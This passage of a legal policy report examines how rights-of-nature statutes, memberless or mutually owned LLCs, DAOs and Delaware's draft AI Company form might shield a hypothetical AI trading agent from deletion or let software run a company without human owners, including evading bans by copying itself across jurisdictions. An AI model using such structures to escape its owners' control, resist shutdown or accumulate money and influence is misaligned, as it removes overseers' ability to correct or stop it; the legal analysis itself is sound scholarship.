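Stone proposed that anyone who thought a river was in danger could ask a court to appoint a guardian, perhaps an environmental group, with the right to inspect the river and sue in its name. Damages would go into a trust fund for repairs. He saw that the guardian would be hard to supervise because no human beneficiary would have a reason to keep watch, and suggested that the state's attorney general, who already oversees charitable trusts, do the supervising.

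In a footnote, Stone mentioned computers among the things to which readers might extend his analysis. He warned in the same footnote that it is hard to say where a natural object ends. A guardian might speak for one stretch of a river, the whole river or the entire water cycle. Stone asked what would happen if the guardian of a stream lost a case and the guardian of the larger river system then sued the same polluter. He thought courts could handle this by letting interested guardians join the first case. A statute for Halyard would need a similar rule, or the developer might defeat a claim on behalf of one copy and then face another on behalf of the underlying model.

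Justice William O. Douglas took up Stone's idea within months. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, wanted to stop Walt Disney's company from building a $35 million ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in a Californian national forest. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organisation must show that the project would injure it or its members to have standing, and that a long-standing interest in the problem is not enough.

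Douglas, dissenting, would have let the valley sue in its own name, since ships and companies already do. People with an "intimate relation" to the valley, such as those who hiked, fished or camped there, would speak for it. He did not want to leave that to federal agencies, which he thought were too close to the industries they regulated.

Federal courts have not adopted his proposal, and the Sierra Club did not need it to continue its suit over Mineral King. The majority had left the Club free to amend its complaint, so the Club added that its members used the valley. The resort was never built, and Congress later made Mineral King part of a national park.

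Douglas's test would also let too many people speak for the same entity. He thought a zoologist and a logger could both speak for the values a river represents, but they may want opposite things. Halyard's customers and the engineers who maintain it might disagree just as much. A statute can avoid this problem by specifying who may speak for the entity.

### How New Zealand's river statute works

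New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* is the most useful model because it covers so many practical details. It treats the Whanganui River from the mountains to the sea, including its tributaries and "metaphysical elements", as "an indivisible and living whole" called Te Awa Tupua. Section 14 declares Te Awa Tupua a legal person with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one.

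An office called Te Pou Tupua exercises the river's rights and powers. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one of its two members, the government nominates the other, and the two sides appoint them jointly for three years. Neither side can remove a member without the other's agreement. The office must act in the river's interests, publish an annual report and submit to an audit by the Auditor-General. Its members are not personally liable for what they do in good faith.

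Two other bodies support the office. An advisory group has three members, one each from the Whanganui iwi, the other iwi and local councils. A strategy group of up to seventeen people includes representatives of tourism, farming, recreation and conservation. It writes a plan for the river's health and decides by consensus, or by a 75 percent vote if consensus fails.

The money comes from the government. *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, a summary by Te Tari Whakatau, the agency that negotiates settlements with Māori, lists a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health, to which anyone with a suitable project can apply. The government also agreed to pay $200,000 a year for twenty years towards the office and its advisory group, and $430,000 to set up the strategy group and prepare its plan. The Whanganui iwi received a separate $81 million.

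The rest of the statute limits the effect of the declaration of personality. The river became the owner of the parts of its bed that had belonged to the government, and the office cannot sell them. It did not gain ownership of the water or the fish. Private property rights, public access and existing permits continue. Someone who wants to take, dam or divert water does not need the office's consent, although the authority considering the application may treat the office as an affected party. Officials making decisions about the river must take its status into account, but the office has no general veto.

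These limits matter on the Whanganui, where a hydroelectric scheme has diverted water from the river since 1971. The Whanganui iwi have always opposed the scheme, but the statute left its permits in force. Genesis Energy, which runs the scheme, appoints a member of the strategy group.

Under the statute, the government remains responsible for pollution that happened while it owned the riverbed, and for structures and authorised activities that were already there. If the office incurs a new liability over the riverbed and cannot pay, it must notify the iwi's trustees and two government ministers. They may agree to help but don't have to, so a creditor could still go unpaid.

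### Why some river rights lasted and others did not

The Whanganui statute received royal assent on 20 March 2017. On the same day, the High Court of Uttarakhand, a state in northern India, declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna legal persons. The case had begun as a dispute about illegal building and the sharing of water between states. According to I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, the court had already ordered the national government to set up a management board for the Ganges.

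The judges relied partly on the Indian cases that treat idols as juristic persons. They gave the rivers the "rights, duties and liabilities of a living person", according to SCC Online, an Indian legal database, and put three officials in the position of parents: the director of the national programme to clean the Ganges, the state's chief secretary (its most senior civil servant) and the state's advocate general. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Uttarakhand (India) High Court Case* describes a second ruling that month, which gave two glaciers rights "equivalent to the rights of human beings".

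The state government appealed against the river ruling, asking whether people harmed by a flood could sue the chief secretary and whether the state would have to pay (HuffPost India, 2017). It also objected that the rivers flow through other states, according to the legal news site Bar & Bench. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling on 7 July 2017. *Aren’t Rivers Juristic, Legal Persons And Living Entities?* (Krishna, 2017) quotes the order, which is one sentence long and gives no reasons. The court therefore did not decide that the liability problem invalidated the ruling.

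The state's fear that its chief secretary would be personally liable was probably exaggerated. The ruling treated the rivers as minors, as the magazine Down To Earth noted, and a guardian does not usually have to pay for harm that a child causes. But the court had made the rivers liable without giving them any money. Flood victims would have had a claim against a defendant that could not pay, and so a reason to pursue the state instead. If a court recognised Halyard in the same way, the shipping firm that lost money would be in a similar position to the flood victims. A legislature can provide a fund when it creates the liability, which is much harder for a judge to do.

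The Lake Erie Bill of Rights failed mainly because it was vague. In 2019 voters in Toledo, Ohio, whose tap water comes from the lake and had at times been unsafe to drink, gave Lake Erie a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A farm business sued the next day. In February 2020 Jack Zouhary, a federal judge, struck the measure down because nobody could tell what it prohibited. It might have covered spreading fertiliser on a field or catching a fish. He also held that the city had no power to regulate a lake it shared with several states and Canada.

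A statute that gave Halyard a right to "continue" or "flourish" would have the same weakness, because the developer would not know whether it could retrain the model or shut down half the copies. A judge could apply a more specific rule, such as a ban on deleting the weights without ninety days' notice.

Ecuador's rights of nature are almost as broad as Toledo's, but they have lasted. Unlike Toledo's, they are in the national constitution, which voters approved in 2008. The constitution gives nature a right to exist and to regenerate its cycles, and a separate right to be restored, in addition to any compensation owed to people. Anyone may ask the authorities to enforce these rights.

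In 2011 two landowners used the rights of nature in Ecuador's constitution on behalf of the Vilcabamba River, after a provincial government widened a road and dumped the rubble in the water. They won, although they later complained that the province had not cleaned up properly. Ten years later Ecuador's Constitutional Court stopped mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest rich in rare species, and cancelled the permits. The court later recognised the rights of individual wild animals in the case of Estrellita, a woolly monkey. Judges have gradually given the constitution's broad wording a more definite meaning. In November 2025 Ecuadorians voted against calling an assembly to write a new constitution, which kept the provisions in place.

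Colombia's Constitutional Court had no such text when it recognised the Atrato River in 2016. It reasoned from the constitutional rights of the Indigenous and Afro-Colombian communities on the river's banks. Illegal gold mining had poisoned their water with mercury. The court ordered the government to produce plans for cleaning up the river and ending the mining. It also told the government and the communities each to provide a guardian, and the communities chose fourteen people to share their role. The ruling lasted because the country's highest constitutional court made it against the national government, which could not appeal.

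Spain's Mar Menor is a saltwater lagoon on the Mediterranean coast. Fertiliser from nearby farms had fed algae there, and thousands of dead fish had washed ashore. More than 600,000 people signed a petition for a law, and parliament, which had clear authority to protect the environment, made the lagoon a legal person in 2022. The law set up a committee of representatives, a monitoring commission and a scientific committee to carry it out, and allows anyone to sue in the lagoon's name. The far-right party Vox challenged the law, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in November 2024.

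A national statute with specific duties is the safest of these routes for an AI system. A constitutional right would be more durable, but it is very unlikely while most people doubt that AI systems have interests. A city council that recognised Halyard would face the same problem as Toledo, because Halyard's servers and customers could be outside the city.

### What the new statuses have changed

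The legal effects are fairly easy to see. Courts in Ecuador have stopped projects that had government permits. New Zealand used the model again in January 2025, when Parliament gave legal personality to Taranaki Maunga, a mountain sacred to local Māori. Later legislation has to allow for the river as a landowner. The *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, which would settle other claims in the area, has a clause for land whose legal description includes part of the riverbed belonging to Te Awa Tupua.

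Funding for guardians is substantial in New Zealand and much less certain elsewhere. A guardian without a budget depends on volunteers or on the government it may need to sue. Setting up a working office can also take years. Spain did not issue detailed rules for the Mar Menor's guardian bodies until February 2025, more than two years after the law passed.

It is hard to show that legal personality has made any water cleaner, because governments often grant it together with new spending or stricter pollution rules, which might have helped without it. On Colombia's Atrato River, illegal mining and mercury pollution continued for years after a court recognized the river's rights. The river's guardians could report this to the court, but they could not police a large basin where armed groups profit from gold.

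The Los Cedros ruling was easier to enforce because the court could identify the companies with permits and cancel the permits before the companies did much damage. The planned deletion of Halyard is closer to Los Cedros than to the Atrato, because one known company plans to do one irreversible thing on a fixed date. If a legislature decided to prevent the deletion, a guardian would have a good chance of enforcing that decision, at least while the developer remained within reach of the courts.

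### An outline statute for Halyard

An equivalent statute would have to override the state's exclusion law, if there is one, and settle at least the following points.

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Entity | One legal person for each released version of the model, consisting of its weights and the copies' stored records |
| Representatives | A public office with two members, for fixed terms; a minister nominates one and a national scientific academy the other |
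| Funding | A deposit from the developer before release, to cover storage and the office's costs |
| Powers | To receive notice of deletion, inspect the system, ask a court for a delay and keep a stored copy; no power to trade or to run the system |
| Liability | The developer remains liable for harm from running Halyard; the deposit covers only the office's own debts, and the government covers any shortfall |

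Treating each version as one entity avoids creating several thousand legal persons. The river statute identifies the Whanganui's catchment by a numbered survey plan. For Halyard, the developer could similarly lodge a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

A model can change after release, much as a river can change course. When the Whanganui shifts, government land that becomes riverbed generally passes to Te Awa Tupua, and the government takes back its former riverbed when the water leaves it. A statute for Halyard would need a rule for retraining. It could let the developer update the model as long as the developer stored the old version. Otherwise the developer could avoid the law by retraining Halyard into something else and claiming that it had deleted nothing.

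The stored records are more awkward than the weights, because they contain customers' instructions and past deals. A shipping company may have good reasons to want its records destroyed, and privacy law may require their destruction. The statute should probably let customers withdraw their records, even though the office might then be unable to restore a particular copy as it was.

Stone's most useful suggestion for the office's powers is a duty to report before acting. He admired a 1969 American statute that makes federal agencies report on a major project's environmental effects, including alternatives and any irreversible loss, before going ahead. He wanted to extend this duty to private companies and let a guardian stop any project that lacked a report. A similar rule could require Halyard's developer to file a report before deleting it, explaining why storage would not do. This would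 cost little and not require anyone to decide whether Halyard has experiences. A determined developer could treat the report as a formality, so the office would also need the power to ask a judge for a delay.

The deposit should be affordable, since storing weights costs far less than running thousands of copies. It would still burden small developers, so a legislature might exempt systems below a certain size or level of ability. The exemption would also keep the office from having to store every abandoned chatbot in the country.

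The liability provision gives Halyard fewer duties than the river has so that the developer can't use Halyard, whose deposit is only large enough to pay for storage, as a liability shield. Leaving liability with the developer is also fair, because the developer still runs the system and earns money from it.

### Where the comparison with a river breaks down

The biggest difference is ownership. New Zealand gave the river only those parts of its bed that the government already owned. Halyard's weights are private property, so in the United States a legislature that transferred them to a new legal person would have to pay compensation. The outline statute avoids a transfer, but the developer could still argue that a compulsory stored copy exposes its trade secrets. A court might accept that argument if the office's security was poor.

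A river also has a physical condition that scientists can measure. Stone argued that guardians can know what nature needs, just as he could tell when his lawn needed water. A guardian of the Whanganui can test for pollution and count the eels. There is no comparable measure of Halyard's wellbeing. Its weights do not decay in storage, and if its trades get worse, that is a problem for its customers but not necessarily for Halyard. The office could check that the files were intact, but it could not learn from this whether preserving them did Halyard any good.

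A river has no will, so it cannot disagree with its guardian or make use of new powers. Giving it "all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person" is fairly safe because two accountable people will exercise them. Halyard can send messages, negotiate and perhaps persuade its guardian to ask for more, which is a reason to list its powers individually and exclude all others. The statute should also say that the office may consider Halyard's messages but need not follow them.

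Stone admitted that a legislature could achieve much of what he wanted without saying that a river had rights, for example by letting more people challenge pollution. He preferred to speak of rights partly because he expected that using the word would lead people to think of further rights. That prospect may attract supporters of AI recognition, but it is also a good reason for opponents to refuse even a modest statute, since the next legislature may add a right to operate or to own property. This worry is more serious for a trading agent than for a river, because a trading agent could use those rights to gain money and influence.

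Unlike a river, Halyard also has competitors. If anyone could sue on its behalf, as anyone can for the Mar Menor, a rival company could use the law to inspect the developer's model or delay its next product. Only the office should therefore be able to sue, although others could complain to it. If the office became too friendly with the industry, as Douglas feared of federal agencies, a court could review its refusal to act.

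Many of these laws are as much about people as about nature. Whanganui Māori had protested since the nineteenth century against the destruction of their eel weirs and the loss of their river. The 2017 statute settled their claim and recognises their saying "I am the River and the River is me". This history helps explain why the government paid so much and why iwi choose one of the river's two representatives. Halyard's customers have no comparable history with it, and a few years of using a trading service would not justify a similar settlement.

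A historical claim is not essential, since hundreds of thousands of Spaniards supported legal status for the Mar Menor lagoon without one. But they could see the dead fish, and many had swum there as children. A campaign for an AI companion with millions of devoted users might attract similar support. A campaign for a cargo-trading agent probably would not, even if the agent's claim to protection were equally good. A legislature that waited for public demand could therefore start by protecting the systems people like most.

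## Using company forms that already exist

Forming a company takes only a short form and a filing fee, whereas a law making a river a legal person needs a majority in a legislature. The official who registers a limited liability company (LLC) checks a few details, such as its name and address, and does not ask who or what will make its decisions. Nobody has to decide whether an AI system is a person, because the company is the legal person. If the company's rules treat the system's decisions as the company's decisions, the system can in practice buy, sell and sue through it.

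John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that nothing in the laws of several states clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) repeat the point in an article about a new Delaware company form for AI agents. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so an official who registers companies now makes the argument too. But even if these state laws don't clearly prevent the arrangement, they may not permit it.

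### Who owns the company and who runs it

In most companies that use AI, human managers use it as a tool. If a shipping firm's director approves the trades that an AI system suggests each morning, the firm is bound by them just as it would be if she had used a spreadsheet.

Sometimes humans own the company but leave an AI system to run it. An owner might look at the accounts once a year and otherwise let Halyard trade as it sees fit. The owner can still change the company's rules, take the profits or close it. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article that supports AI managers for private, noncorporate firms, explains that a corporation's managers must be natural persons, while other firms can have any legal person as a manager. Halyard is neither a natural person nor a legal person, so it could not formally hold the post. The owner could get much the same result by writing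 into the company's rules that the company will do what Halyard decides.

A company with no human owner would give Halyard far more independence, because nobody inside the company could overrule it. Such a company is much harder to set up. A news story about a "zero-human company" may describe one that a human still owns.

### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, worked out how to create a company with no human owner. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the fact that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank. A program could run a network of vending machines and pay people to restock them, but it would have no legal identity of its own. An LLC could supply one. The later version of the method, in Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, has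 four steps:

1. A human founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member, which is the term for an LLC's owner.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC. It provides that the company will act as the software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

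The agreement can refer to any system whose output a court could verify, so the software does not have to be intelligent. Bayern claims only that the software gains the practical ability to make contracts, own property and take part in lawsuits, and leaves aside constitutional rights.

The founder's withdrawal is the controversial step, because LLC statutes usually dissolve a company that has no members. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model law, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, according to *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019). One of the act's grounds for dissolution is "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". But this ground is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change, so the founder could write an agreement under which the company continues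 without members indefinitely. The drafters' official comment supports this reading, because it describes the grounds for dissolution as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or the state.

The wording in Delaware and New York is less helpful. In LegalFix's published text, a Delaware company can survive the loss of its last member if a new one joins "within 90 days or such other period as is provided for" in its agreement. The *Delaware Limited Liability Company Act* applies to companies with "1 member or more than 1 member", which does not obviously include a company with none.

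New York allows 180 days, or another period that the agreement sets, to find a new member, according to the text on the New York State Senate's website. Under the 2013 version on Justia, the last member's legal representative must by default agree in writing within that time to continue the company and to join it or let someone else join. Both states allow more time, but their laws seem to be written on the assumption that a new member will be found. If a founder set the period at a thousand years, a judge might well treat it as an evasion.

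### Scherer's objections and Bayern's answers

The method's main critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer. According to Bayern, Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) argues that the statutes' definitions rule out a company without members. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. The statutes also refer throughout to members and managers, which suggests that somebody must fill those roles. One New York provision calls a manager "him or her", which Scherer takes as a sign that the legislature expected humans to have ultimate control.

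A similar argument about pronouns helped defeat Stephen Thaler's claim that a machine could be an inventor. The argument is weaker here because, as Bayern points out, companies in New York have managed other companies for decades. He also notes that New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law lets a company exist for months with no members. Virginia's law lets a company begin with no members. Lawyers use such provisions to register "shelf" companies, which they keep until a client needs one.

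These examples show that a company can lawfully have no members for a time, but not that a legislature would accept a company that never had any again. Scherer objects more broadly that even if the literal text permits such a company, judges would reject the result as absurd, because legislators wrote these laws for businesses that belong to people.

Bayern answers by asking how the issue would reach a court. Suppose a robot acting through a memberless LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and sue. It is hard to say what wrong they have suffered. The seller has been paid, so returning the house would give the seller a windfall. Dissolving the company would not end it immediately either, because it would have to wind up its affairs, which can take years, and during that time it could still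 sue and collect what it is owed.

This is persuasive about the neighbours, but someone with a better claim could bring the challenge, such as an unpaid creditor or a state attorney general. No American court appears to have ruled on a memberless company that software controls. Until one does, the doubt alone could cause trouble, because a bank can refuse to lend if it is unsure whether its customer legally exists.

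A founder can also avoid leaving a company without members. She sets up two LLCs with agreements that require them to follow the software's decisions, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, as the statute seems to require. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that a company can last without members but thinks this arrangement would probably work in all or nearly all states.

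Another of Bayern's variations leaves humans as members but makes them powerless. The founder pays a thousand strangers a small sum to join, requires 990 of them to approve any change, and pays twenty of them to vote against everything, so no change can pass. Four friends who favoured the project could do much the same by requiring that all four agree before anyone interfered with the software. Their company would be less independent than one with no human members, since the friends might all change their minds. A member can also ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, although courts rarely agree.

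### Competition between states for registrations

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA when he wrote his article, thinks nobody should experiment with companies controlled by programs, because the threat of prison does not deter a program and a company would let it trade and accumulate money while hiding that it is a program. But he doubts that governments can stop such companies.

His argument starts from company law in the United States and much of the world, which lets a company register in one place and follow that place's rules for its internal affairs almost anywhere it does business. Governments earn fees from registrations, which supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A state that banned companies without human controllers would lose some of those fees, because founders could register elsewhere and existing companies could move their registration.

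LoPucki adds that software can hedge by copying itself. If ten jurisdictions are each 90 percent likely to ban such companies, a program with a company in all ten can expect one to survive on average. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But states often copy each other's laws, so the real chance would probably be lower.

LoPucki also tested whether Delaware would register a corporation with no human managers. Delaware law requires a corporation to have a board of directors unless its founding certificate provides otherwise. He filed a certificate for BA 230 Corporation saying that it had no board and that a company called BA 230 LLC would manage it, and Delaware accepted the filing. This shows that registration is not much of an obstacle, but it does not settle whether the certificate would hold up in court.

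Secrecy makes enforcement harder still, because most states do not ask who owns or controls a new company. In 2018 LoPucki thought a federal disclosure bill was unlikely to pass. Congress did pass a disclosure law in January 2021, but he was largely right that reform would be difficult, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

His argument is stronger against a ban by one state than against federal action. Congress could require banks and tax officials to refuse to deal with any company that has no human controller, wherever it registered. A founder could evade this rule by lying about who was in charge, but the government could prosecute her for the lie.

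### Blockchain organisations, registered and unregistered

State laws on decentralized autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are the nearest thing to a legislative experiment with software-run companies. Members of a DAO usually pool money and vote with digital tokens. Programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, carry out some of its rules. Several states had already changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate through code when Reyes (2021) reviewed the subject. Vermont created a blockchain-based limited liability company (LLC) in 2018. Wyoming's 2021 law let a DAO register as an LLC, and the original version of the law also let it describe itself as "algorithmically managed".

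In 2024, Wyoming added a form for nonprofit DAOs, which must have at least a hundred members. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that the school's technology law clinic has explored whether an AI system could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO or hold a membership interest in one. No court has tested either possibility. The term "algorithmic management" also overstates what the programs in a typical DAO do. They carry out fixed rules, which human token holders can vote to change.

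Many DAOs never registered, and some of their founders hoped this would put them out of reach of the law. In 2021 the two founders of bZeroX handed control of the company's online trading platform to what became Ooki DAO. One of them had told users that the change would protect the platform from regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO in 2022 for offering illegal trading.

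The judge in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* let the agency deliver court papers through the platform's help chat box and online forum, after the agency had also served the founders as token holders. He treated the DAO as an unincorporated association that could be sued. Nobody appeared to defend it, and in June 2023 he entered a default judgment holding that it was a "person" under the federal commodities statute. He ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The founders and their company had already settled for $250,000.

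The risk to people behind the software was larger in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency and earns rewards on it. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money, and sued the DAO and four investment firms. Lido's side argued that it was only software, but in November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because the complaint described an organisation that people ran. He held that Lido could be a general partnership, which the law creates automatically when people carry on a business together for profit. Partners are personally liable for the business's debts. He let the claims proceed against three of the firms, which had allegedly taken part in governing Lido, and dismissed those against the fourth.

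Both rulings are limited as precedents because nobody contested the final judgment against Ooki, and Judge Chhabria had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true. But they show the risk of running Halyard without registering a company. If several customers took over the trading business together and shared the profits, a court could treat them as partners and hold each liable for all of the shipping firm's losses.

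An LLC would protect its members from the company's debts, but not from claims about their own negligence. Bayern accepts that someone who designs an unreasonably dangerous system and sets it running could be liable even if an LLC owns it. So a founder who withdrew from Halyard's company could still have to pay for a fault she had left in the system.

### Whether Manfred formed its own company

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that provides financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. JBizNews reports that the project cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. Manfred had also reportedly obtained a federal tax number, opened an insured bank account and set up a cryptocurrency wallet.

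Nearly all of this account comes from ClawBank. Its developer, Justice Conder, told CoinDesk that "to the company's knowledge" no AI agent had done this before, according to Claw Times. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats the story as the developer's claim. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain company, goes further, saying no human signed the founding documents. The blog Rentier Digital says Conder "filled a form" and ClawBank's software handled the rest.

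It is not publicly established who owns Aineko LLC or who signs for it, but the official forms suggest that a human was involved. Ohio requires an authorised representative to sign a new LLC's articles, and an agent in the state to agree to receive legal papers. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires applicants for a company tax number to name a "responsible party", who must be a human with their own taxpayer number. Manfred could have entered a human's details on these forms, but it has no taxpayer number of its own.

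Conder or someone connected with him is probably behind the company, with Manfred automating the paperwork. That would still be a practical achievement, since Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had said in March 2026 that AI agents could not open bank accounts because they fail the identity checks. But nothing in the reports suggests that a human owner withdrew, as Bayern's method requires.

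The banking company Meow is more open about the human's role in a commercial service it started later the same month. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announces that Meow's customers can have an AI agent form an LLC and open its account in a single conversation, with the agent guiding a human founder through the process. Aineko is registered in Ohio, where appointing Manfred to manage it would be void if the state passes its pending bill on AI personhood.

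### What Halyard could obtain now

A customer who wanted to keep Halyard trading could register an LLC this week, remain its only member and adopt an agreement that lets Halyard make the trades. The company could buy cargo space, keep the profits and sue a shipping firm that broke a contract. She would still need the developer's cooperation, because the developer owns the model and plans to delete it. A licence to run one copy would be enough to start trading, but the developer could refuse to renew it.

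If the developer sold the company a full copy of the weights, Halyard would gain some protection, because the company would own the model that made its decisions and could refuse to delete it. But a creditor who won a judgment against the company could have the weights seized and sold like any other asset. The agreement would also have to specify which copy and version of Halyard was in charge. If it referred to "the latest version", the company could replace the Halyard that the customer had set out to save.

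Even a company that followed Halyard's every decision would need people for several tasks.

| Task | What Halyard could do | What still needs a human |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the company | Prepare and submit the form | Founding the company and signing for it |
| Receiving legal papers | Read them and propose a response | A registered agent, either a resident of the state or a company that provides the service |
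| Getting a tax number | Fill in the application | A responsible party with his or her own taxpayer number |
| Opening a bank account | Supply the company's documents | At least one person with significant control of the company, whom the bank must identify |
| Going to court | Find evidence and draft arguments | A licensed lawyer, because a company cannot represent itself |

Bayern anticipated some of these problems. Software could accept cryptocurrency if it had no bank account. The company's founder could hire a lawyer in advance, so it would not lose a lawsuit merely because nobody answered it. He also suggested a state could require such a company to have a digital address for court papers. But many cargo companies want payment in ordinary money, and the company would still have to deal with the tax authorities.

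Tax and banking rules may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a memberless company than the LLC statutes that Bayern and Scherer disagree about. A founder can truthfully give her name to the IRS and the bank while she controls the company. After she withdraws, she has to tell the IRS who the new responsible party is, and there may be nobody she can honestly name. Federal tax rules also classify an LLC by whether it has one owner or several, and do not clearly provide for an LLC with no owner. The customer would do better to remain the owner, although she could then sell the business or switch Halyard off at any time.

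## Creating a company form for AI agents

An owner who lets Halyard run an ordinary LLC relies on a statute whose drafters probably never considered AI managers. Delaware is considering a company form designed for them. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with one owner and an AI agent as manager. AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which officials relax some rules for approved firms and monitor the results.

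Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of non-human corporation the same month (Markovic 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). Delaware's draft matters more to American lawyers because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in the state, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

### Who wrote the Delaware draft

The draft came from the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, a state advisory body. The commission (2025) reported that its sandbox subcommittee, under Patrick Callahan, would draft legislation based on ideas from a group formed by the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez. Spotlight Delaware, a local news organisation, reports that the principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards Layton and Finger.

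Norm Ai's role is less clear. The company, which sells AI tools for legal and compliance work, says it leads a public-private partnership developing the "framework for industry engagement" with AICs (Norm Ai, 2026). *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, by The Innovation Attorney, goes further and says the statute was drafted with Norm Ai after investors valued the firm at $1.2 billion in June 2026. That order of events is hard to reconcile with a draft dated 2 June.

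Norm Ai has a commercial interest in the result, whoever did the drafting. Every AIC would have to document its agent's actions, prove that it has enough capital and report to officials, and Norm Ai, which sells compliance software, could expect some of these companies as customers. The state has a financial interest too. Patibanda-Sanchez, who would also chair the committee that admits companies to the trial, told the commission in June that a new entity form would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", about a third of which already come from company taxes and fees. LoPucki predicted that states would compete to register AI-run companies, and the state's interest in revenue makes that more plausible.

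By December 2026 nobody had introduced the bill. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, confirmed on 19 November that it was still a draft. Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, had said in June that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. The bill would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass, because it imposes a tax.

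Delaware's plan has already attracted attention in Washington. On 26 October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports his warning that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office was reviewing the letter. Such a law could stop the plan before Delaware votes on it.

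### The member, the manager and the money

An AIC has exactly one member, or owner. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the member as a person or an entity, and the definitions allow either. But only an entity organised in Delaware may apply to the sandbox, and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals. So a customer who wanted Halyard to run an AIC would first have to form an ordinary company to own it.

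An AIC dissolves if it loses its member, so it cannot continue as a memberless company, and one AIC cannot own another. But the draft does not stop an ordinary Delaware LLC from being the member, even if that LLC's own agreement requires it to follow an AI system's decisions. A founder could therefore have the AIC owned by an LLC that itself has no human owners. The admission committee might notice this, since an applicant must name an individual as its contact, but the draft leaves it to the committee to decide whether to object.

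The manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions towards "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision". The manager is also the company's legal agent, so the contracts it makes bind the company. Where the draft is silent, ordinary agency law applies, and it often protects an outsider who reasonably believed that an agent had authority. The draft does not support the Innovation Attorney's account, in which a contract binds the company only if a compliance system can prove that the AI acted within its authority.

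To make this work, the drafters extended "person" to include an AI agent, but only where the word refers to the manager. Thaler's cases had pointed to this kind of amendment. The amendment gives Halyard no rights outside the role of manager and very few within it. The member picks the manager and may change its "structure, abilities, and training" at will, as long as a summary in the operating agreement stays accurate. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, but under the draft only the member may start a case in the company's name.

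On capital, the member must put in enough cash, or securities that are almost as good as cash, to make the company "adequately capitalized". The company passes that test if

- it can continue in business and pay its debts as they fall due;
- its capital is sufficient for the business it does;
- its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount; and
- it holds at least that minimum in cash or near-cash.

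The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure or formula for it. An AIC that fails the test may not pay its profits to the member.

The activity log comes from a short clause requiring the manager and the member each to document any action it takes in a signed record, which may be electronic. The sandbox rules also require the member to keep business records for at least two years after the trial. The shipping firm could learn from a log of actions which trades Halyard made, but not why.

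Another clause is more useful for that. A court would presume that the company knows every fact its agent holds or can infer from its training, and that the agent intended any consequences a prudent human would have foreseen. Without this rule, the shipping firm would have to work out what Halyard knew and intended from its reasoning logs, which Markovic notes could run to millions of documents.

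### Getting into the sandbox and out again

A committee with ten voting members decides which applicants to admit. The members include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission, and the governor and the Secretary appoint the rest. The applicant describes the risks to the public, explains how it would wind the business down, and lists every state rule it wants to be exempt from. The agency responsible for a rule can refuse the exemption, and criminal and consumer protection law always apply.

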